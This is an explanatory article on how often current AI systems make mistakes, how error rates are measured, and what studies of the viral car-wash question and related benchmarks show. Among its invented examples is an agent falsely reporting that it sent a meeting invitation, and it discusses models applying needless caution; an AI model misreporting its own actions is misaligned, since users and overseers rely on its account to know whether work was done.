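# Mistakes made by current AI systems: how often, of what kinds, and why errors on easy tasks matter in high-stakes use

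## What counts as a mistake and how an error rate is measured

AI systems now solve some problems at the level of published research but still sometimes fail at tasks most people find trivial, such as noticing that a car has to be present to be washed. A silly error is a mistake on a task that most competent people do correctly with little effort. *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), an account by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) of a workshop held there on AI testing, reports that a system that handles a complex differential equation may also answer that 2.11 is greater than 2.9. Lawyers, doctors, programmers and car passengers now depend on systems that make such errors.

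It is easy to show that AI systems make mistakes but much harder to establish how often. An error rate is the share of attempts that are wrong. It depends on what counts as an attempt, how the testers chose the attempts, and who judged the results.

### How a language model produces an answer

Most of the systems discussed here are language models, programs that continue a text piece by piece. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how each piece is added. Software cuts the text so far into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, and turns the scores into probabilities. A decoder then picks one token, often by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, and adds it to the text. This repeats until the answer is complete. With a vocabulary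 of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10^93 possible continuations that are twenty tokens long.

No step in that loop checks an answer against the world, but developers have added two things that help. Many models now write out intermediate reasoning, sometimes at great length, before giving a final answer. Many also work as agents, meaning that they carry out a task in several steps by using software tools. The surrounding software reads part of the model's output as a command (such as to search for something or run a program), executes it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again.

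The random draw of each token is the most obvious reason the same question can get different answers. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 and "No" a probability of 0.3 as the first word of its reply. About three in ten runs (a run is one attempt by a system at one task) will open with "No", and the rest of the reply will usually follow from that opening. A setting called temperature controls how likely the decoder is to pick less likely tokens, and at temperature zero it always picks the most likely one.

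Even then the answers vary, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links nine countries and the European Union. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains one cause. Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the make-up of a batch changes the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. This creates tiny rounding differences, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found the rounding effects negligible for tokens with probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Answers can also vary because providers may replace a model without changing its name.

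Agents also vary because web pages and databases change between runs and an early difference affects later steps. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a customer-support agent given the same message may ask a clarifying question in one run, look up the account in another, and pass the case to a person in a third. A screenshot of one wrong answer therefore shows that a system can fail, but it is almost no evidence of how often it does.

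### Kinds of mistake

Mistakes differ in what goes wrong and in how anyone would notice. The following examples are invented.

- A false fact: a user asks when the town library opened, and the model answers 1911. It opened in 1934. Researchers call a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact a hallucination.
- A missed requirement: a user wants a dinner menu for a guest with a nut allergy, and the dessert is almond cake.
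- A slip in an exact procedure: the model adds a column of fourteen numbers, drops a carry, and gives a total that is 100 too low.
- A misread image: the needle of a kitchen scale stands at 350 grams in a photograph, and the model reports 530.
- A wrong action: an agent with instructions to archive last year's invoices archives this year's.
- A false report of an action: an agent writes that it has sent a meeting invitation, and the mail log shows that no message left the server.
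- An omission: a summary of a tenancy agreement leaves out the clause that doubles the rent after six months.

Anyone with a calculator can catch the wrong total. The omission is harder to catch because the summary reads well, and only someone who goes back to the agreement will find the gap. The false report poses a different problem, because users often look first at the agent's own account to see whether the job is done.

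One attempt can also contain several mistakes. An agent that archives the wrong invoices and then reports success has made two, and a wrong total may result from misreading a photograph of the column of numbers. A tester has to decide in advance whether to count such cases as one failure or two.

### Choosing what to count

The same system's error rate can differ tenfold depending on what is counted. Suppose a model writes 100 summaries of 20 claims each, and 30 of the 2,000 claims are false, spread across 15 summaries. The error rate is 1.5% per claim and 15% per summary. If a manager reads a new set of five summaries before each of 20 decisions, between 15% and 75% of the decisions rest on at least one faulty summary, depending on how the faulty ones cluster. All of these figures are correct, so a vendor and a critic could cite very different rates without misleading any reader who checks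 what was counted.

Abstention, when a model says it does not know instead of answering, further complicates the count. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly and declines 30, its error rate is 10% of all questions, or 14% of those it answered. A second model that guesses instead of abstaining might get 70 right and 30 wrong. A ranking by accuracy alone would place the second model higher, even though it gave three times as many wrong answers.

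### Choosing the questions

A representative sample comes from actual use and contains each kind of question in the proportion that people ask it. Adversarial questions come from someone trying to make the system fail. A selected test set contains questions its makers kept because models failed them, so its scores do not estimate everyday error rates.

Testing a model only on questions it has already failed can greatly exaggerate its error rate. Suppose a researcher writes 10,000 questions, runs a model on all of them, and publishes the 200 it got wrong. The model's error rate on that run was 2% over the full set, but 100% over the published set. On a new run it would probably get some of the 200 right, because some of the original errors were due to chance. A rival model that fails on different questions may score higher still on the published set without being any more accurate over the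 full 10,000. Such sets are useful for finding weaknesses and for checking whether a later model still has them.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is performance across the larger population of similar questions from which the test could have come. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain, and two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. If a test's questions were selected for difficulty, the similar questions are also unusually hard, and no statistical correction can turn a score on them into an error rate for ordinary use.

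Benchmark questions can also leak into a model's training data, in which case the score overstates how well the model would do on new ones. In July 2026, NIST announced a testing programme that keeps its data from developers to prevent this, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

### Graders, answer keys and human baselines

A program can mark numerical answers by comparing them with the correct ones, but free text needs a human reader or, increasingly, a second language model with a marking scheme. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking model graders against human judgements on a representative sample. The marking rule also affects the measured error rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that in tests for harmful output, a stricter judge that flags borderline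 cases raises the measured rate even though the model stays the same.

If the answer key is wrong, a correct answer counts as an error. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, examined subsets of fifteen older benchmarks on which models already scored well. They gave each question to several models and inspected by hand every question where at least one model disagreed with the key. Some keys were clearly wrong, and other questions had no good answer. One arithmetic problem, for example, has ten cattle stalls in its first sentence and twenty in its second. In a sample of 300 school-level word problems from the GSM8K benchmark, the researchers discarded 26 as badly written and corrected the key for one more.

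The cleaning removed 77% of the apparent model errors on SVAMP, another set of simple word problems, and 48% on GSM8K, but only 10% on a set of pronoun puzzles and 5% on high-school mathematics. Many real errors remained. In one puzzle, a person stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out badly "because it got full of ink", and most of the models misidentified what "it" was. The models date from January 2025 or before, so the counts are weak evidence about current ones. The number of faulty questions found is also a minimum, because a question with a wrong answer key was not inspected if every model's answer matched the key.

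A human baseline is the score of people who receive the same task under stated conditions. A baseline is especially important for silly errors, because saying that most people find a task easy is a claim about their success rate. The conditions include who the people were, how long they had, whether they could look things up, and whether they had any reason to read carefully. Tired strangers answering fifty questions in a row for a small fee may do worse on a question that a puzzle writer's colleagues all solved over lunch. According to the network's guidance, baselines should also be statistically robust.

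An error rate applies to a particular version of a model with particular settings. The network asks testers to record the version, the provider, the wording of the prompts, the temperature, the amount of reasoning the model may do and whether its safeguards were on, since two providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Access to web search can also matter. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) repeated the same prompts across search conditions to compare accuracy and consistency.

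### The same average, different behaviour

Consistency is the extent to which repeated runs of the same task give the same outcome. One agent might always complete the same 80% of its tasks and always fail the rest, while another has an 80% chance of completing any task on each run. Both succeed on 80% of runs, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) observes that accuracy alone cannot distinguish such agents.

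Pass^k, a measure from *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, does separate them. It is the chance that a system succeeds on all k runs of the same task, averaged across tasks. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. *T1-Bench* (2026), another agent benchmark, reports both.

| Measure | Always fails the same fifth | Fails at random |
|---|---|---|
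| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass^5 (all five runs succeed) | 80% | 33% |
| pass^10 (all ten runs succeed) | 80% | 11% |
| pass@5 (at least one of five succeeds) | 80% | 99.97% |

The 33% is 0.8 to the fifth power. Which agent is better depends on the job. If the owner can learn which tasks the first agent fails, people can do those tasks and leave the rest to the agent. The second agent is better when correct results are easy to identify, as when a programmer runs tests on new code, because someone can rerun the agent until its result passes. Retrying is not an option once an agent has sent a refund to the wrong customer.

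NIST's statistical report gives a real example, in which a group of models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks from a benchmark of difficult problems. One task consisted of word problems about small tables, and the other involved judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, results varied less between runs of the same question and more from one question to another, while failures on the logic task were more scattered.

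To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times, count the c successes, and calculate the fraction of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. Eight successes in ten runs give 56 such groups of five out of 252, or 22%. For an agent whose true success rate is 80%, the estimate averages 33% over many repetitions, but a single set of ten runs can give a very different figure. Long streaks are even harder to estimate. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) compared estimates of pass^60 from ten runs per task with reference values and found that the simple method was off by about 12 percentage points on average. A statistical model that first estimated how success rates were spread across tasks reduced the average error to about 5 points.

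### What a clean record can show

A system that has never failed in testing may still fail, and a short calculation gives the limit of what the record supports. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Kaur credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who formalised the bound in 1983.

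| Runs without a failure | Failure rate the record still allows |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A system that completes ten runs without a failure could still have a failure rate of one in four, though ten runs feel like a fair trial to most people trying out a new tool. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. The same arithmetic applies to human baselines. If ten people all solve a puzzle, that does not establish that nine in ten people would.

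Informal approval rules tend not to account for this. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) examined repeated runs of recipes for adapting a model to a task. Rules that approved a recipe based on its mean or median result passed nearly as many recipes after five runs as after 59. When the researchers applied such rules to half of a recipe's runs and then checked the other half, the approved recipes exceeded the tolerated share of failures nearly half the time.

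A larger number of tests without a failure supports a stronger claim about the error rate, but doesn't show that the rate is zero. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) tested a system that turns plain-language descriptions into a formal engineering notation and found no final failures in 604 cases. The paper gives an upper bound of about 0.5% on the failure rate, which applies only to cases drawn from the same mixture as those tested. Under the stopping rule in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026), an event that happens on average once in 200 trials still has about a 22% chance of not occurring in 299 trials in a row.

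The assumption most likely to fail is that the runs are independent. Running one question 3,000 times measures the error rate on that question only. Running 3,000 rewordings of it is somewhat better, but the runs will tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than 3,000 independent runs would.

### Stated confidence

Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gives each answer a confidence of 90%, and gets 70 right. A well-calibrated model would have got about 90 right or stated a confidence of 70%. Chance alone does not explain the 20-point gap, since with 100 questions the uncertainty around 70% is roughly nine points either way.

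A miscalibrated confidence figure does harm when someone acts on it. An office that sends every answer below 80% confidence to a person for checking would check none of these 100 answers and let all 30 errors through. If the model had given 70% confidence for every answer, it would have been calibrated, and the office would have checked all 100. Neither version helps the office find the 30 wrong answers. To do that, the model has to give lower confidence for its wrong answers than for its right ones, a distinct property that testers measure separately from calibration.

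### Error bars and current guidance

Statistical practice in AI testing has not kept up with the growing number of tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a methods paper from the AI company Anthropic, treats the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a larger population, as a pollster treats voters. The standard error of a score p on n questions is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. A score of 80 out of 100 therefore has a standard error of 4 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from about 72% to 88%. Many published differences between models are smaller than that. According to *evalci* (2026), the scores of one model tested twice can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

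Miller's formula needs adjustment when questions come in groups. In a reading test with many questions about each passage, a model that misreads a passage may get several wrong, and on one such test the corrected standard error was about three times the uncorrected one. Many tests of silly errors also have fewer than a few hundred questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, report that the usual approximation gives error bars that are too narrow for tests that small.

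Asking each question more than once reduces the variance of a model's score, but only up to a limit. In Miller's worked case, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, asking everything twice cuts the variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half. More repeats can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, since this changes the behaviour being tested. To compare two models, he recommends giving both the same questions and analysing the difference on each one, which is more precise because models tend to get the same questions wrong.

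Official guidance now makes many of the same points. NIST released a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* for public comment in January 2026. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advised testers to run several trials per question, calculate beforehand how many questions they need, report uncertainty with every result, and choose statistics that fit the purpose, using an average for typical performance and a worst case for assessing risk. This guidance does not cover how to interpret results, and it refers readers elsewhere for the difficulties specific to testing agents.

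### Why "AI" has no single error rate

An overall error rate would need an agreed mixture of tasks, and none exists. A model that is wrong on 1% of short factual questions and 40% of clock faces would have an overall error rate of 1.4% if one request in a hundred concerned a clock and the rest were short factual questions. If half concerned clocks, the rate would be 20.5%. The mixture differs between users and shifts as people find new uses, so a figure for all use would be out of date as soon as anyone had computed it. It would also count a misspelt name and a deleted database as one error each. In announcing a framework for assessing AI applications, NIST (2026) observes that requirements and evaluation methods vary significantly between fields.

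A usable error rate is narrower and takes longer to state. In an invented example, a named version of a model, at its default settings and without web search, gave the wrong total for 12 of 400 invoices. An auditor had drawn the invoices at random from one firm's records for March. Two experienced clerks with the same invoices and no time limit got 3 wrong.

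## The car wash question

In February 2026, social media users began telling chatbots that they wanted to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asking whether to walk or drive. The car has to be at the car wash, so the answer is to drive, but many chatbots recommended walking. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) traces the question to a 15 February post by a Mastodon user who got the wrong answer from Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. However, 柯 (2026), in *洗車場距離50公尺「開車去還走路去」？*, an article on the Taiwanese news site ETtoday, reported on 13 February that the question was already spreading on X.

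In the exchange 柯 describes, ChatGPT favoured walking partly because driving might get the car dirty. A Taiwanese influencer then tried ChatGPT, which again recommended walking, and Gemini, which recommended driving and asked whether the user planned to wash the car by telekinesis. Some readers replied that ChatGPT had answered correctly for them.

### Fifty-three models, ten runs each

A few days later, Opper, a company that sells access to many models through a single gateway, ran a larger test (Wunderlich, 2026, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*). Each of 53 models received the question with no other instructions and had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning. In the first run, 11 models chose "drive". Opper then ran every model ten more times.

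| Correct answers in ten runs | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |

The five models with perfect scores were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Ten correct runs out of ten are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%.

The overall success rate hardly changed with repetition, although Wunderlich writes that the results got worse. The models were right in 21% of the single runs and 20% of the 530 repeated runs (106 correct answers). The repeated runs did show that a few models gave most of the correct answers, and that some of the 11 correct answers in the single runs were luck.

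The usual reasons in the wrong answers were that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. Some of the right answers had poor reasons too. On the single run, Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" on the grounds that producing the food that fuels a walker pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten later runs it gave the same argument but chose "walk" every time. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

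Opper has a commercial interest in these results, because it sells tools for supplying models with context and the article recommends context as a remedy. Opper has published the data from every run, so others can check the counts.

### How easy the question is for people

Many people objected that humans would fail the question too. Opper therefore had Rapidata, which collects answers from large numbers of people, put the same forced choice to 10,000 participants. Of these, 71.5% chose "drive", with a sampling error of less than one percentage point either way.

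The result fits the definition of a silly error only loosely. Most people got the question right, but more than a quarter got it wrong, a high failure rate for what Wunderlich calls a trivial question. He had expected more people to choose "drive". One explanation is that many participants barely read the question; he describes them as having two buttons and no time to think. But inattention would have to be very common to explain the whole result. If everyone who read the question chose "drive" and everyone else tapped at random, 57% of the participants must have tapped at random.

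More careful people do better on questions of this kind. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paid trained annotators $35 an hour to judge everyday scenarios with a similar hidden requirement. In the 100 scenarios the researchers kept, the annotators chose the action that met the requirement 96.5% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to discard scenarios on which people disagreed. People's error rate could therefore range from a few percent to nearly 30%, depending on how attentive they are and which questions they get.

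GPT-5 was right in seven of its ten runs, and Wunderlich compares this with the 71.5% for people, but the two numbers measure different things. The human figure is the share of people who answered correctly when asked once, and someone who understands the question will probably give the same answer tomorrow. GPT-5's figure comes from one model that gave different answers to the same prompt, so a user can't tell in advance which answer it will give.

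### Whether the question is clear enough

Another common objection is that the question leaves out too much. The user never says where the car is, and may want to look at the queue first. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes a social media user who called the example stupid and unclear. On this view, a good assistant would ask what the user means, which Opper's forced choice did not allow.

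Two IBM scientists reply in the same article that an assistant that kept asking such questions would soon annoy people. One of them, Marina Danilevsky, says the challenge tests whether a model can work out what a user intends. The question does say that the user wants to wash the car, and the models' explanations give little sign that they read it another way. Jo sorted one model's wrong answers and found that about 70% considered only distance, while about 20% added reasons such as saving fuel. In the remaining 10% or so, the model acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking.

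Some evidence supports the objection, however. Li and colleagues had people rate several versions of each of 141 candidate scenarios and kept only the scenarios with a clear preferred answer. They rejected their own car wash scenario, even after a rewrite. People may not have found the original question unclear, because a scenario could also fail on one of its variants. But the famous example may be less clear-cut than others of its type.

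The other IBM scientist, Chris Hay, says the models that fail are typically small or have extended reasoning switched off. Opper's results only partly fit this. Grok-4-1 was right in eight of ten runs with reasoning and in none without it. But Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, was right only twice, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a low-cost model, was right every time.

### How distance affects the answer

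To find out what drives the answer, Li and colleagues ran seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on their own hardware. This let them read the probabilities of the two answers directly. They placed the word "Final:" after the question, so that the model had no room to write out any reasoning, and computed a score from the probabilities of the next word:

s = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE)

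A score of zero means the two answers are equally likely. At +2.2, "walk" is about nine times as likely as "drive", and at −2.4, "drive" is about eleven times as likely as "walk". When the car wash was 100 metres away, six of the seven models gave "walk" a higher probability than "drive" in all six wordings of the question, and their average scores ranged from +2.2 to +13.8.

The researchers then varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. The table gives the results for three of the models.

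| Model | Score for coffee shop at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | First tested distance favouring "drive", coffee shop | First tested distance favouring "drive", car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

If a model applied the rule that the car has to be there, distance would not matter. Its scores for the car wash would form a flat line below zero. None of the seven models produced such a line. In each one the car wash scores fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee shop scores (the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.97), but from a lower starting point:

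s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee shop, d) + δ

Here d is the distance and δ is a roughly constant shift, which averaged between −2.0 and −10.1 depending on the model. The need for the car shifts every model towards driving, but at short distances the shift is too small in six of them to outweigh their tendency to recommend walking. Qwen3-32B, for example, would still recommend walking to a car wash a kilometre away.

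GPT-OSS-120B gets the car wash question right because it only slightly favours walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a modest shift is enough to make it choose driving. Its success also depends on the format. In Opper's test, where it had to supply reasoning, it was right in one run out of ten.

A sloping line isn't a mistake in itself, since a model can give the right answer at every distance as long as the whole line stays below zero. Similarly, when the researchers varied the price of a cheaper shop that could not do the job, the scores changed with the price, but five of six models favoured the right shop at every price. The distance results also describe only how the scores respond to the wording, and they come from models that had no chance to reason in writing.

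### Right answers that come from caution

GPT-OSS-120B's result points to a problem with scoring such questions. A model that always recommends driving over walking would pass the car wash question every time, but it would also recommend driving to someone who only wanted to buy a gift card at the car wash.

Li and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios, each in two versions. In the "Active" version a hidden requirement applies, and in the "Removed" version a small edit takes it away. Changing a couch to a lamp, for example, means the user no longer needs a car to get it home. At least four of five raters had to agree on the better action in each version, and the edit had to reverse their choice. The researchers fixed the scenarios before running any model on them, then ran each version seven times on ten models.

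Their main measure is selectivity:

S = p_A − p_R

Here p_A is how often the model chooses the action that meets the requirement when the requirement applies, and p_R is how often it chooses the same action when the requirement is removed. Claude Opus 4.6 chose that action in every run with the requirement (p_A = 1.00) and in 18% of the runs without it (p_R = 0.18), so S was 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. The first row of the table below is hypothetical, and small mismatches in the other rows are due to rounding.

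| | p_A | p_R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that always picks the cautious action | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 would rank first among the ten models on a test made up only of Active questions, but it ranks fourth on selectivity. All ten models applied absent requirements more often than they missed real ones, so a conventional test would have overstated how well they all performed. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters, and the difference was well within the statistical uncertainty.

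Selectivity counts both kinds of error equally, which makes sense for testing whether a model responds to the requirement at all. But one error often has worse consequences than the other. Someone who walks to the car wash has to go back for the car, while someone who drives a lamp home unnecessarily loses very little.

### Which requirements models miss

The same researchers had earlier tested a broader set of 500 prompts, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), on 14 models. In 142 of the prompts a hidden requirement conflicts with a tempting shortcut, and the models chose correctly 84.2% of the time on average. The requirements fall into five groups:

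- Presence: an object has to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash.
- Capability: the method can't do the job, as when someone wants to carry a sofa home on foot.
- Validity: a precondition does not hold, such as driving on a flat tyre.
- Scope: the place does not offer the service.
- Procedure: a necessary step or time window is missing, for instance because the shop is closed.

Average accuracy was 61.5% on presence and between 82% and 93% on the other four groups. Presence was the hardest group for 12 of the 14 models, and scores on it ranged from 29% for Llama 4 Scout to 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Accuracy was also lower when the shortcut was more tempting. In 19 scenarios written with three strengths of cue, it was 84% with the weakest cue and 70% with the strongest.

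Models showed the same weakness on CORE-100, under stricter conditions. In its 16 presence scenarios, the ten models together met the requirement in 73% of runs, compared with at least 92% in every other group. GPT-5.4 met it in only 47% and missed no other type of requirement in the whole set. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro met it in every run. Li and colleagues conclude that frontier models have not solved the car wash problem, but their figures suggest that the best models come close on this part of it and that those models' remaining errors are mostly unnecessary caution.

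### Noticing the problem and carrying on

A model may give a bad answer because it lacks the relevant fact or because it fails to use it. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* They call it salience bias when prominent but irrelevant details, especially numbers, draw a model away from what a task requires. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as ones that involve carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes. The requests include an average of six numbers each, such as prices and distances, which may prompt the model to calculate.

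To pass, a model has to point out the problem and decline to produce the plan. The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, did so for 54.8% of the requests, and eight models did so for less than 30%. The models did worse on requests that contained more numbers.

In many failures, the model identified the problem early but produced the plan anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44% of its responses. Wu and colleagues report that it complied 86% of the time after identifying a problem, but that figure excludes cases in which it identified the problem and declined. With those included, GLM-5.1 complied in about 62% of the responses where it identified the problem at the start. The same calculation gives about 20% for Claude Opus 4.7.

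The researchers then returned to these cases with four of the models. When they pointed out the impossibility, or asked about it without the surrounding task, the models gave a sound answer more than 90% of the time. The researchers concluded that the task framing suppresses knowledge the models have. That is well supported for these cases, but the researchers had selected responses in which the model had already mentioned the problem, so the models could be expected to have the knowledge. The follow-up did not cover the many responses in which a model never raised the problem, and some of those may reflect real ignorance.

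To build SaliTrap, the researchers kept requests that a model had failed and rewrote those it handled too easily. All four models they used for this selection were among the 12 they later tested. The set includes up to five versions of the same basic idea, so the requests are less varied than their number suggests. There is no human baseline.

### Prompts as a remedy

If models have the knowledge but don't use it, better instructions might help. Jo, who develops an interview coaching product called InterviewMate, tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Jo ran the question 20 times with each set of instructions, with the car wash 100 metres away. With no instructions, the model was never right. Adding facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway, raised the score to 6 out of 20. A template called STAR, which makes the model write out the situation, task, action and result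 in that order, raised it to 17.

Jo attributes the gain to the "task" step. In all 17 correct answers, the model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash. In the three wrong answers, it had described the task in terms of the person. Once the model has written about moving the car, it is much more likely to continue with "drive".

The benefit did not carry over to a real product, InterviewMate. A follow-up paper, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the STAR template alone, the model was right in all 20 runs, and then in all 100 runs of a later set. With the same template inside InterviewMate's instructions, which are more than 60 lines long, it was right in none of 20 runs with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another.

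Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to give its conclusion first. In a separate manual test, the model began one response with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the template, and ended by telling the user to drive. But in the 20 failed runs with the first profile, Jo's scoring found no mention that the car had to be there, so the model does not seem to have reached the right reasoning too late. The long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate answering an interviewer, which may have mattered as much as its length. Because the follow-up did not test Sonnet 4.6 without instructions, it is unclear how much of the 100% was due to the template.

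Prompts can also appear to work because they make a model more cautious about every request. Wu and colleagues found that three different warnings raised scores on SaliTrap for both models they tested, but every request in that set is impossible. A warning that made a model object to feasible requests too would raise scores just as much.

Paired scoring can detect this. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models, and only one of the 12 comparisons showed a reliable gain in selectivity, of 0.04, for a model that was already among the most selective. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the conditions for reaching the goal had raised its score on HOB from 66% to 75%. On CORE-100, the same prompt barely changed how often it met real requirements but made it apply absent ones more often, so its selectivity fell by 0.04. A fourth prompt, which asked models to imagine that the most prominent thing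 in the question was unavailable, cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53.

These results are less conclusive than they look. CORE-100 required models to give their choice on the first line of the response, which may have limited how much they could reason in writing before answering. The two benchmarks also differ in several ways, and the researchers do not claim to know which difference explains GPT-5.4's contrasting results.

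Graders can introduce the same bias. When Li and colleagues gave a grading model a description of the hidden requirement, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the Removed questions as wrong. When they gave it only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no mistakes.

### After the question became famous

Scores on the original question are now hard to interpret because newer models may have been trained on it. In a later Opper poll, *I want to wash my car*, five of six models chose "drive", including GPT-5.2, which had been wrong in all ten runs in February. In another Opper poll, one model supported its answer by noting that top models such as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 pass the test. In the IBM article, Danilevsky says the example no longer works because models have learned it.

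Learning the answer to one question may not fix the underlying weakness. None of these tests covers a model released since September 2026, but CORE-100 used the versions available in July, five months after the question spread. In one of its scenarios, the ten models had to choose between walking and driving across the street to have new tyres put on a car. On average, they chose to drive only 46% of the time.

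## Counting, parity and matching brackets

The number of ones in a string of digits is not open to interpretation, so a program can mark every answer. The parity of a string of zeros and ones is whether the number of ones is even or odd. The string 11000 contains two ones, so its parity is even. In tests published in January 2026, GPT-5.2, a flagship model from OpenAI, got this wrong. It also misjudged whether the brackets in `((((())))))` balance. They don't, because there are five opening brackets and six closing ones.

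### The zero-error horizon

Both failures come from a search for the model's zero-error horizon, the largest problem size up to which it makes no error at all. The search works as follows:

1. Generate every possible problem of size 1 and put each one to the model.
2. If all the answers are right, do the same for size 2, then size 3, and so on.
3. At the first wrong answer, stop. The horizon is the size just before it.

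If the size of a parity problem is its number of digits, GPT-5.2's error on 11000 means that its horizon is at most four. A horizon of four would still be very unlikely to come from luck, since there are 30 strings of one to four digits and random guessing would get them all right about once in a billion attempts.

A model with higher average accuracy can have a shorter horizon. A model that missed only the string 11000 among the 62 binary strings of up to five digits would be 98.4% accurate and have a horizon of four. A model that missed only the single digit "1" among all strings of up to 20 digits would make one error in about two million but have a horizon of zero. On multiplication, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B made fewer errors than the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B (2,032 against 2,360) but had a shorter horizon.

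The horizon therefore suits a user who needs to know where a model can be trusted without checking. It does not measure how often the model fails beyond that point, and a model that passed every problem once may still fail one of them on a second run. The search also requires rapidly increasing computation, because each extra digit doubles the number of parity problems. When researchers can run a model themselves, they can make the search up to ten times faster by processing the shared beginnings of questions only once and using other shortcuts. That is enough to test parity on strings about three digits longer.

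### Which GPT-5.2 failed

Developers can choose how much reasoning GPT-5.2 writes out before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, the settings run from "none", the default, to "xhigh". Developers who want the model to run code have to include a suitable tool in their request. Judging by how the model is supplied, the failures most likely come from the default setting, with no written reasoning and no tools.

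If so, the results show only what GPT-5.2 can do when it has to answer at once, not what it would do at a higher setting or how the separate version OpenAI offers for ChatGPT-like behaviour would respond. GPT-5.2 is also no longer the company's newest model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for the most demanding tasks.

### Why short exact tasks are hard

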